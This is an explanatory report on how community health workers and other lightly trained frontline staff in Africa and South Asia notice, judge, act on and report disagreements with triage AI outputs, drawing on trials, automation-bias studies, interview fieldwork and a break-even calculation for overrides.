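# Designing triage AI outputs so that frontline workers with little training can contest them

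## Who uses triage AI with little training, and what does it mean to contest an output?

Triage is sorting people by how urgently they need care, testing or referral. In much of Africa and South Asia, the person doing the sorting is not a doctor and now often gets advice from software that scores chest X-rays, checks clinical notes or answers typed questions about a patient.

Suppose a community health worker (CHW), someone briefly trained to give basic care and advice in her own community, visits a two-year-old with a fever. She enters the child's age, temperature and symptoms into an app, which shows "No referral. Treat at home." But the child is limp and will not drink. The worker has seen many feverish children and thinks this one is very ill. The health centre is three hours away, and the family would have to pay for the trip.

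Either she or the app may be right. What happens next depends on whether the app included a question about drinking, whether she can reach anyone for advice, whether the family will travel on her advice despite the app's output, and whether anyone reviews the case afterwards. The case is hypothetical but plausible. Rwanda's national app for CHWs uses a closed decision tree, and Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, warn that it may handle unusual presentations badly.

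### The operators

The operator is the frontline worker who receives the output and acts on it. That covers people with very different jobs.

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers (CHWs). Menon and colleagues describe them as typically having limited formal clinical training. They treat a short list of common conditions by following a national algorithm, on paper or in the app.

Most community health workers (CHWs) in India are Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who number nearly a million. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) describes them as women, typically with a high-school education, who get minimal supervision and wait for expert advice. According to a letter to the states from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2026), ASHAs get eight days of induction training and 20 more days within the first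 18 months, plus 14 days for newer duties such as screening for chronic disease. An ASHA can register for the certification exam without a school certificate if she has a signed statement that she can read and write.

Workers with little training can still have long experience, however. The 61 ASHAs whom Wadhwa and colleagues interviewed had served for 14.9 years on average, and the 20 in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) had served for between 7 and 21 years. Such a worker may know a great deal about sick newborns but nothing about how software goes wrong. ASHAs are also in a weak position to contest a government app's output. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, classes them as volunteers, who earn a fixed monthly incentive plus task-based payments.

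A Community Health Extension Worker (CHEW) in Nigeria holds a three-year diploma. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 21 CHEWs in the city of Kano. According to the paper, CHEWs generally work under a nurse or a Medical Officer (a full physician), but may in practice be the main provider at a rural post. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small proportion of Nigerian primary care patients see a Medical Officer. In the Kano clinics, a physician was always available in person or by telemedicine, and the CHEWs said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of their patients to one. A CHEW at a remote post has the same diploma but nobody on site to refer patients to.

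Kenya's clinical officers have training much closer to a doctor's. *The status and future of emergency care in the Republic of Kenya* reports that they complete a three-year diploma or a four-year degree and then a one-year internship, while Kenyan doctors complete six years of medical school and a one-year internship. *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems* finds that about one in ten clinical officers also has specialty training. Kenya has roughly 200 family physicians for more than 54 million people, and *Family Health Clinical Officers* (Linley, 2024) reports that clinical officers already provide much of the country's primary care.

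*Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection* (Useni, Eneogu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Nigerian tuberculosis programme in which ten radiographers ran ten portable X-ray units after basic training on the equipment. All ten considered themselves proficient with the machine. But radiographers are skilled in taking good X-rays, and reading them is a radiologist's job. Programmes buy image-reading software largely because radiologists are scarce.

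A finding about one group may not apply to another. A clinical officer who ignores a bad alert has four years of training and can write the prescription herself, while an ASHA given the same bad advice has a few weeks of training and has to persuade a family. Results from clinical officers therefore probably overestimate how well ASHAs can judge a clinical recommendation. But the ASHA likely knows more about what the household can afford and whether the mother-in-law will allow the trip.

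### What the operator sees

Three kinds of output matter here, and each leaves a different opening for disagreement.

One kind of output is a score with a threshold. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, on a scale such as 0–1 or 0–100, and people who score at or above the threshold go on to a molecular sputum test such as Xpert (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025, *Scanned*). An operator may object to the score for a particular image or to the threshold, which somebody else chose, and these objections need different remedies.

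Another is an alert or comment on a clinical record. In Kano, the CHEW wrote a provisional diagnosis and plan, and a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, returned comments on the note. The CHEW then revised the plan or left it unchanged. Some systems show such comments as warnings that staff can dismiss. Here the operator has committed to a view before the advice arrives, so they at least have something to compare it with.

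The last is a chatbot answer. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes Mani Devi, an ASHA in Rajasthan who saw an underweight newborn and did not know how serious it was. She typed a question in Hindi to ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot, asking what a baby that age should weigh. Within seconds it answered around 4 to 5 kilograms. The model could not examine the baby, so the quality of its answer depended on her question. A chatbot answer also has no threshold for the worker to dispute and, unless someone builds one, no place to record that she disagreed.

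### Four steps of contesting

Writers on AI governance mostly use "contest" to mean an appeal by the person a decision affects. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, most of which described a process after the decision, with notice, an explanation and an accessible route of appeal. Such a process is of little use when a child is very ill and needs care that night. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) takes up the wider idea of a system open to human intervention throughout its life. It repeats the warning that a "human in the loop" is not enough without a real exchange between the people subject to decisions and the people in control. The frontline worker belongs to neither group. She passes the output on to the family, and any objection she has must go back to the people in control.

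For her, contesting an output means noticing that it may be wrong, acting on that doubt, and having the objection considered. This process can be split into four steps, illustrated below with the earlier example of the feverish child.

To contest the output, the worker has to notice that it may be wrong. The child's limpness is her main clue, but the design of the screen matters too. If it shows only "No referral", she cannot see that the advice is based on age, temperature and cough, and not on whether the child is drinking.

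She then has to judge whether her doubt is sound using evidence from outside the tool, such as a second temperature reading, the printed protocol or a phone call to a nurse. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* treats disagreement between clinician and system as "a diagnostic signal", a reason to check the inputs and, when the stakes justify it, get a second opinion. Asking the tool again does not provide outside evidence, and it can make the answer worse. The same paper cites a test of ten LLMs in which asking only "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

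A worker who is fairly certain that an output is wrong still needs the power to act. A clinical officer who disagrees with a "no referral" result can just write the referral. An ASHA can only persuade the family to go to the clinic, and the result gives them a strong argument for staying home. An app that does not allow a referral slip after that result would make things worse.

The fourth step is that someone considers the objection. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, separates the ability to lodge a challenge from an institution's duty to answer it, and counts it as a failure if the institution receives a challenge but doesn't respond. Liu's cases are sepsis alarms in American hospitals, but the distinction applies equally to a feedback button that nobody monitors. By this stage the sick child is hopefully already on the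 way to care, so the fourth step is for the next child with the same symptoms.

A tool can fail at any one of these steps, and the chances of getting through them multiply. Suppose a worker who faces a real error has an 80% chance of getting through each step once she has passed the one before. She acts on the error about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and gets a hearing about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% is arbitrary, but the chances multiply whatever the figure. In this example, perfecting any single step raises the chance of a hearing only from 41% to 51%. If nobody can get through one of the steps, improving the others doesn't help.

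### Measuring the tool and the worker

Two of the standard measures describe the tool, and three describe what the worker does with it. For the examples, suppose the app assesses 100 children, 20 of whom need referral. Its output is right for 90 of the 100 children and wrong for the other ten.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of those who need referral, the share with the output "refer" | 18 of 20 = 90% |
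| Specificity | Of those who do not need referral, the share with the output "no referral" | 72 of 80 = 90% |
| Overreliance | Of the wrong outputs, the share the worker follows | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Underreliance | Of the right outputs, the share the worker rejects | 9 of 90 = 10% |
| Discernment | Share of right outputs followed minus share of wrong outputs followed | 90% − 60% = 30 points |

Wadhwa and colleagues use the same formula for discernment but call it "calibrated trust", which is a slightly misleading name. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a willingness to rely on something, from reliance, which is what a person does. A worker can distrust an output and follow it anyway. Workers score zero on discernment if they follow every output or if they ignore every output.

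In the example, the worker's discernment is clearly positive, yet she makes more wrong decisions than if she had accepted every output. She catches four of the ten errors but rejects nine right outputs, which leaves 15 wrong decisions instead of ten. The tool gives nine right outputs for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can add more errors than her catches remove.

But some errors do more harm than others. Only two of the app's ten errors would leave a sick child at home; the other eight are unneeded trips. If both sick children are among the four errors the worker catches, and most of her own mistakes send a healthy child to the clinic, many people would accept her mistakes in exchange for getting the sick children treated. Anyone who claims that overrides help or hurt should therefore specify which errors they are counting.

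### Why the question is pressing now

Many CHWs already use these tools. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports CHW programmes in Africa, cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries. About 80% used AI in their daily work, half had received no or very brief training in it, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override it. The sample is small and may lean towards better-connected workers.

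Last Mile Health's own project in Ethiopia, HEP Assist, is an example of the move toward CHWs using AI directly. For now, CHWs phone a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool built on health ministry protocols and talks them through the case. By March 2026, more than 650 CHWs had used it in over 6,700 consultations. The next step is to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 CHWs, with no call agent in between. That should be faster, but it also removes a clinically trained person who could have disagreed with the output before the CHW heard it. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes SMARThealth GPT, a maternal health chatbot in India that aims to support more than a million ASHAs.

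The best argument for moving quickly comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 101 CHWs record clinical questions in Kinyarwanda, based on their typical patients, and kept 5,609 of them. General practitioners (GPs), senior nurses and five LLMs answered the questions. Six senior doctors rated the answers to a final random sample of 506 questions on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, omissions and likely harm. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians, with Gemini-2 averaging 0.83 points more than the GPs. When the questions were in Kinyarwanda, Meditron produced unusable text, while the other four models scored about 0.15 points lower but still higher than the clinicians. A GP's answer cost $5.43, compared with less than half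 a cent for a model's.

Style probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers, and the clinicians lost most heavily on omissions. The models in the study are old by now, but *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with clinicians in Kenya, using blinded physician panels, and its result agreed with the Rwandan one.

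Even if the models beat the local GPs, scale is one reason CHWs should still be able to contest them. Menon and colleagues report 92% accuracy for the best model in the Rwandan exercise. If every CHW in Rwanda asked it one question a day, it would give about 4,800 wrong answers daily. GPs, at the 73.3% accuracy they estimate, would give about 16,000. In practice, the worker has to catch these errors because experts can't check every answer. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that reviewing one answer per CHW per working day would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their raters.

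The other reason is how the study prepared its questions. The CHWs had a one-day workshop on describing a case completely, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 submissions, about one in five, for poor structure, bad audio or too little information to answer. The high scores cover only the remaining questions. On a home visit, nobody screens the question first, and if it leaves out that the child has stopped drinking, only the worker is in a position to know.

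## Can workers with little training tell a wrong output from a right one?

In the closest test so far, workers could barely tell wrong outputs from right ones. The CHEWs in Kano followed 37.3% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to a physician's, and 33.5% of those that would have taken them further away. The difference, which measures their discernment, is 3.8 points out of a possible 100. Both rates are calculated from counts published by Abaluck and colleagues.

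### The Kano trial

Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine every patient, in addition to having a panel read the notes afterwards, as many studies of clinical AI do. This makes their trial unusually good evidence on whether the advice suited the patient.

Between late January and late May 2025, 21 CHEWs at two private clinics saw 660 patients. For each patient, the CHEW wrote one plan before seeing the LLM's comments and one after. Nobody carried out either plan. A physician then saw the patient from scratch, treated them, and later rated the two plans in random order without knowing which came after the comments. For the first few weeks, a software fault always put the unassisted plan first, so the researchers discarded those ratings and kept those from the 491 later visits. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection,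 which gave results that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans.

In response to the LLM's advice, the CHEWs revised the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. For 95% of patients, they reported that the LLM had helped them give better care.

The physicians saw little difference between the assisted and unassisted plans. They found at least one error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the comments, which could easily be chance. They thought the two plans equally harmful in about half the cases and split almost evenly on the rest. Slightly fewer of the assisted plans left out a needed drug (down 2.5 points from 38%) or a needed care instruction (down 2.2 points from 41%), while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was also weak evidence that the comments removed a few of the most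 harmful plans, which would matter a lot if a larger trial confirmed it.

The laboratory results were no better. The CHEWs had ordered malaria tests for 54% of patients in a season when under 3% had malaria, and the LLM's comments improved this only to 50%. The comments also led to 27 extra anaemia tests, of which one was positive. Among the adults the researchers screened, 11% had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. For one patient who did have malaria, the LLM advised confirming a positive test before treatment, but the CHEW deleted the test and kept the drug.

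The results were weak because much of the LLM's advice was poor and the CHEWs did not filter it well. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and the CHEWs followed 34% of them. About 53% of the recommendations would have moved the plan towards the physician's, 35% would have moved it away, and the rest had no clear direction. The table leaves out the unclear ones and splits the others by subject. Its last two columns show the number of changes towards the physician's plan minus the number away from it.

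| Subject of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed | Net helpful changes per 100 patients | Net if CHEWs had followed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | +10 | +6 |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | −4 | −12 |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | +10 | +21 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | +13 | +51 |
| All | 37% | 34% | +30 | +66 |

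The bottom row hides differences between types of recommendation. CHEWs showed discernment of around 17 points on prescriptions and 22 points on advice to patients. They had next to no discernment on laboratory tests, where they would have done better to ignore the LLM altogether. This fits their work, since they give out common drugs and advice every day and may have less feel for when a test is worth ordering.

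These figures are rough because they rely on another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the recommendations and label the ones the CHEWs had followed. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. The physicians had ordered a test for four of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, so some of the "unhelpful" recommendations about anaemia may have been right.

The CHEWs also reported an LLM error at only 0.5% of visits, yet in the exit survey, ten of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that CHEWs reported so few errors because the form required them to explain each one in writing. A programme that judged the tool by these reports alone would have concluded that it rarely made errors.

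### Why reviewers who read the notes disagreed with physicians who saw the patients

Three academic physicians from Kano judged the LLM's comments much more favorably than the on-site physicians did. Working in pairs, they reviewed the notes of 59 patients. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physician had either rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or rated the two plans very differently. The academics found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the comments reduced that share by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans, and the share fell by less than four points with the comments, a drop that chance could explain.

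Much of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. But in their published sample response, for a patient with a painful leg joint, the top item is to recheck and manage a reading of 163/107. An academic reading that file sees a worrying number that the first plan omits and the second addresses. The physician who met the patient may have thought the blood pressure was unrelated to the visit, or that the patient was unlikely to take tablets for years.

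Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academics had more training and may have had a better grasp of long-term risk, and untreated high blood pressure does kill people. But a reviewer with only the file can't see what the CHEW failed to ask or write down, and a plan that fits the note will look good even if the note is wrong. Other encouraging results are open to the same doubt. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria answer health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic, but they were rating only the text of the answers. The Kenyan study of alerts that clinic staff could dismiss also relied on record review.

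### How far the Kano result carries

According to the trial registration by Abaluck and colleagues, the model was OpenAI's o1-mini (12 September 2024 version). It is more than two years old, and current models would almost certainly give better advice. But better advice would not by itself make CHEWs better at spotting bad recommendations, and a stronger model's remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot.

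In other ways, the trial probably overstates how well the average worker would do. Abaluck and colleagues note in a presentation of the results that these clinics' CHEWs are better trained than most. The researchers had also taught them that the feedback could be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with, which is more warning than many users of health chatbots get. But the CHEWs knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have taken less care than with a real prescription.

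### What experience adds

No similar trial has compared CHEWs with more experienced colleagues, so the evidence on experience comes mostly from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a series of mammograms. Each came with a category on the standard scale of suspicion, presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

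| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, someone who copied every one would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the most experienced group, with decades of practice, scored about one point higher.

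That experiment had no condition without suggestions, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% mixes the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. It is also too old and too artificial to support much of a conclusion about current software, but newer studies have found the same kind of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at those cancers. This is the worrying case for triage because "no referral" is also a negative output, and a worker who sees it may stop looking for the sign that would prove it wrong.

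AI that raises false alarms can both help and mislead novices. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The three least experienced were the most easily misled. They confidently dismissed the spots that the AI wrongly flagged in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it, while the three most experienced dismissed them in 19 of 30 both times. The novices also gained the most, finding 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few readings that drop could be chance. The researchers chose the scans for the software's hits and false alarms, so the study can't show what novices do when the software misses something.

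A Taiwanese study, *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), included the readers who most resemble the operators in a tuberculosis programme. It tested 18 people on 125 chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung, and scored each group on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With AI, radiographers with under a year of experience improved from 0.607 to 0.837, and board-certified radiologists from 0.908 to 0.933. The software alone scored 0.965. The junior radiographers gained far more than anyone else but still scored well below the software. Some continued to diagnose a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed only a fold of skin, even with the AI's reading in front of them.

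Even workers who spot an error may not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging residents sometimes classified an image correctly when the AI's estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, the resident still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. General warnings about AI may not help much either. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, Sánchez (2026) reports that physicians with training in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Sánchez adds that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, so the exact size of any of these effects is uncertain.

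All of these novices had far more training in reading images than an ASHA has in clinical diagnosis. If the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones keeps falling as training falls, ASHAs will do worse than the residents, but that is an extrapolation.

### Teams usually beat the person and lose to the tool

The pattern in the Taiwanese study is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of people working with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. They measured differences in standard deviations, where a gap of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group ahead of about 69% of the other group. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did 0.35 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

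*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, teams of a person and an AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. If so, this is a problem for CHWs, because the AI is likely to be better than the worker in the places that most want these tools.

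These averages cover writing, coding and many other tasks, and the individual results vary widely. Only 171 of the 1,955 results contribute to the comparison with AI alone. Medical studies often lack this comparison too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 can't show whether clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone.

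Medical studies that compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone often find that the clinician adds little or makes the results worse. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A later trial, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that readers assisted by AI performed about as well as the software alone, but it included only three studies of assisted readers.

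Much of the loss comes from underreliance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but having access to it did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. The Kano CHEWs rejected 63% of the helpful recommendations, and a tool designed only to make workers more sceptical could increase that share.

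### A break-even test for overrides

A little algebra shows when a worker's overrides do more good than harm. Take a yes/no task such as "refer" or "don't refer", and let

- *a* be the share of outputs that are right,
- *h* be the share of wrong outputs that the worker rejects, and
- *f* be the share of right outputs that she rejects.

If she follows every output, she is right with frequency *a*. If she overrides some, she gains the wrong outputs that she rejects, (1 − *a*)*h*, and loses the right ones that she rejects, *af*. Her accuracy becomes

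*a* + (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*.

Overriding therefore raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*, which is the same as

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Solving for *a* gives a handier version: overriding helps as long as *a* < *h*/(*h* + *f*).

Suppose a worker rejects 40% of wrong outputs and 15% of right ones. Her discernment is the difference, 25 points, which is more than six times the overall figure in Kano. Her overrides raise accuracy only if the tool is right less than about 73% of the time (0.40/0.55). The same skill would therefore raise accuracy from 60% to 67% with a weaker tool but lower it from 90% to 80.5% with a stronger one.

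| Tool is right | *h*/*f* must exceed | If she catches 40% of wrong outputs, she can reject at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% of right outputs |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

The best model in the Rwandan exercise was 92% accurate. For half of her rejections of that model's answers to be correct, a worker would have to be 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

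The test explains why, in the Kano table, selective following beat full obedience on some subjects and lost to it on others. The CHEWs' break-even point was about 57% for both prescriptions and advice to patients. The LLM's recommendations were helpful 53% of the time on prescriptions, just below that point, and 70% of the time on advice, well above it. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists' break-even point was 72% and the suggestions were right 70% of the time, so these radiologists came out barely ahead. The inexperienced radiologists' break-even point was 49%.

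The test assumes that rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, which is true in a yes/no task. When there are many possible diagnoses, the worker must also find the right one, so *h* should count only the errors that she corrects (as it does for the mammograms above). The test also treats all errors as equally serious, and its result can reverse if some are worse than others. Finally, it assumes that the worker's override is the final decision. If she instead phones a nurse who gets the answer right, doubting a correct output only leads to an unnecessary phone call, and the arithmetic no longer applies.

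The weakest assumption is that *h* and *f* stay the same when the tool changes. A worker may reject fewer right outputs as she learns that a tool is good, which would help. But she may also check less, and the remaining errors may be subtler, both of which would lower *h*. The value of *a* also has to be the tool's accuracy on the cases she sees. A figure from a vendor's test set, or from questions that nurses have already screened, will make overriding look worse than it is.

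### Facts that the tool never sees

The worker with the limp, feverish child can reasonably object that the app did not check whether the child was drinking. The app may be right 90% of the time across all children, but it could be far less accurate for children with a danger sign it ignores. The test should use its accuracy for those children.

In a hypothetical example, the app assesses 1,000 children and is right about 900. Fifty of the children have a danger sign that the app doesn't ask about, and it is right about only 20 of those. A worker who overrides the app for all 50, and never otherwise, corrects 30 errors and introduces 20, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. She rejects 30% of the wrong outputs and 2.2% of the right ones, a ratio of 13.5, which is above the 9 she needs to improve accuracy. She can do this without a general ability to spot wrong outputs, as long as she knows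 what the app leaves out.

Nobody seems to have counted how often a worker knows such a fact, though the number is important. The Kano trial comes closest to a test. Abaluck and colleagues kept each CHEW's diagnosis and plan, replaced the CHEW's record of symptoms and examination findings with the physician's record for the same patient, and ran the LLM again. If missing facts were the main problem, the advice should have improved a lot.

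The LLM's recommendations on laboratory tests improved when it had the physician's findings. Recommendations that moved test orders towards the physician's rose from 37 to about 47 per 100 patients, and those that moved them away fell from 49 to about 42. Recommendations on prescriptions and advice to the patient did not clearly change. The LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. Missing facts therefore explain some of the bad advice in Kano but probably not most of it, unless the physicians' notes were also badly incomplete, which the researchers could not rule out.

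That experiment covered facts that a physician had written down, though. A CHW on a home visit knows things that might not be in either the CHEW's note or the physician's, such as whether the mother can read the dosage, or that the last child in this house died of the same symptoms. The swap also can't separate what the CHEWs never found out from what they knew but didn't type, and only what they knew gives a worker grounds to overrule the tool.

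There is other evidence that people and models fail on different cases. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 still scored below leading LLMs working alone because they left out many sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and GPT-5.4's, so the physicians' own contributions were valuable too.

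An obvious remedy is to have the worker tell the tool what she knows and let it answer again, so that she gathers the facts and the tool assesses them. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that is a correlation across studies. It only works if she passes on what she has seen and not her own guess at the diagnosis, since a guess can mislead the model as well as help it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports both effects.

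## Why do community health workers go along with outputs they doubt?

A worker may follow an output she doubts because she could lose more by objecting than by going along. Objecting could lose her time, a supervisor's goodwill or a family's trust, and if she turns out to be wrong, she will have overruled a government app. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and fieldwork with ASHAs, which reveal a lot about their reasons but can't show how often they follow outputs they doubt.

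### What ASHAs expected of a diagnostic app in 2020

The earliest study of the question seems to be *It cannot do all of my work* (2021). Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in rural Uttar Pradesh by phone in the summer of 2020, before LLM chatbots existed. The women had 12 years of experience on average, but only seven had used a smartphone for more than a year.

Before the call, each ASHA watched a short video in Hindi. In it, a CHW examines a feverish baby, suspects pneumonia and scans the baby with her phone. The app reports 65 breaths a minute and diagnoses pneumonia. The CHW tells the mother that the app works most of the time and "shows few errors". The mother is enthusiastic in one version and suspicious in the other, but the ASHAs' answers didn't differ noticeably between the two.

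None of the ASHAs could say what AI was, but after the video many made sensible guesses about how the app worked. Nine thought it must be looking for visible symptoms, such as fast breathing. Many assumed the app already existed, and some expected too much of it, thinking it would also detect hunger or cancer.

The workers thought the app was accurate largely because they saw it as a piece of equipment. One ASHA said that a hand can feel a fever but only a machine can give the exact temperature. Another trusted the app simply because it was a machine. Comparing the app to a thermometer is misleading because a broken thermometer often gives an absurd reading, while a wrong diagnosis can look correct.

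Okolo and colleagues then asked what the ASHAs would do if the app was wrong or contradicted them. The answers overlap. The interviews were open-ended, so an ASHA missing from a count didn't necessarily disagree.

| What the ASHA said | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| She would trust the app | 17 |
| She would know when it was wrong | 15 |
| She would run it again | 12 |
| She would be willing to enter a correction | 10 |
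| She would trust the app over her own diagnosis | 6 |
| She would not want to enter a correction | 5 |
| She would hide the problem from the family | 3 |
| She would drop the app and examine the child herself | 2 |

*Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (Vota, 2026) cites this study as evidence that ASHAs trusted the app almost unconditionally. That overstates the finding, since only six said they would put the app above their own judgement.

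Running the app again makes sense if the first photo was blurred, but several ASHAs planned to repeat the scan until the result matched their own judgement, which can make a false result more likely. Suppose the app detects pneumonia in 90% of scans of sick babies, and a worker wrongly believes that a sick baby is healthy. If she scans up to three times and stops at the first "no pneumonia", her chance of getting that false result rises from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³). This assumes that the app's errors vary from scan to scan. If it makes the same error every time, repeating the scan gives her no new information.

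All of this was hypothetical, since the ASHAs had never used such an app. The app shown in the video agreed with the CHW's own suspicion, so they never saw a disagreement either. Okolo and colleagues thought that in practice many workers would not challenge the output at all.

### What happened with a real chatbot

A later field study, *ASHABot* (2024), tested a tool closer to current ones. It reports on 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan who used a WhatsApp chatbot, also called ASHABot, between May and August 2024, and on 15 of the auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs) who supervise ASHAs. A 15-minute training session included a warning that the bot could be wrong.

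At first, the ASHAs tested the bot with questions they already knew the answers to, and checked its other answers with ANMs, doctors or handbooks. Its answers kept passing these checks, so they checked less and less. By the time of the interviews, they said they would lean towards the bot if it disagreed with their ANM.

Yet in the interviews, 17 of the 18 ASHAs reported no inconsistencies in the bot's answers. The bot answered about 1,350 clinical questions. In a pilot, two doctors had scored its answers at 94% and 85% for accuracy, so if the field questions were similar, dozens of its field answers were at least partly wrong. Many of the errors may have been trivial, but the ASHAs probably missed some that mattered.

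The one exception was the bot's heaviest user, who sent nearly a third of all the messages. The bot recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed they should be taken at night after food. She asked her ANM, who agreed with her, and she kept her view. She also rejected the bot's statement that an ASHA's duties include helping victims of violence. According to the researchers, the bot was right both times.

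The ASHAs said they would side with the bot, but in the only two conflicts anyone described, the worker stuck with what she already believed. One woman's experience can't settle the question, but it shows that heavy use need not lead to deference and that checking with a supervisor can confirm a mistake.

### What stops a worker from objecting

The table matches six causes to the four steps of contesting an output: noticing, judging, acting and getting a hearing. The matches are judgements based on the fieldwork, since nobody seems to have measured how the causes affect each step.

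| Cause | Steps it mainly blocks | Could a change to the output remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of how the tool fails | Noticing, judging | Partly, by showing what the tool heard or left out |
| Low rank | Acting, getting a hearing | No |
| Fear of blame | Judging, acting, getting a hearing | Partly, by telling her to ask someone |
| Lack of time | Judging, getting a hearing | Partly, by making an objection quick to record |
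| Need to persuade families | Acting | Partly, by letting her decide before the family sees the result |
| Monitoring through apps | Acting, getting a hearing | No |

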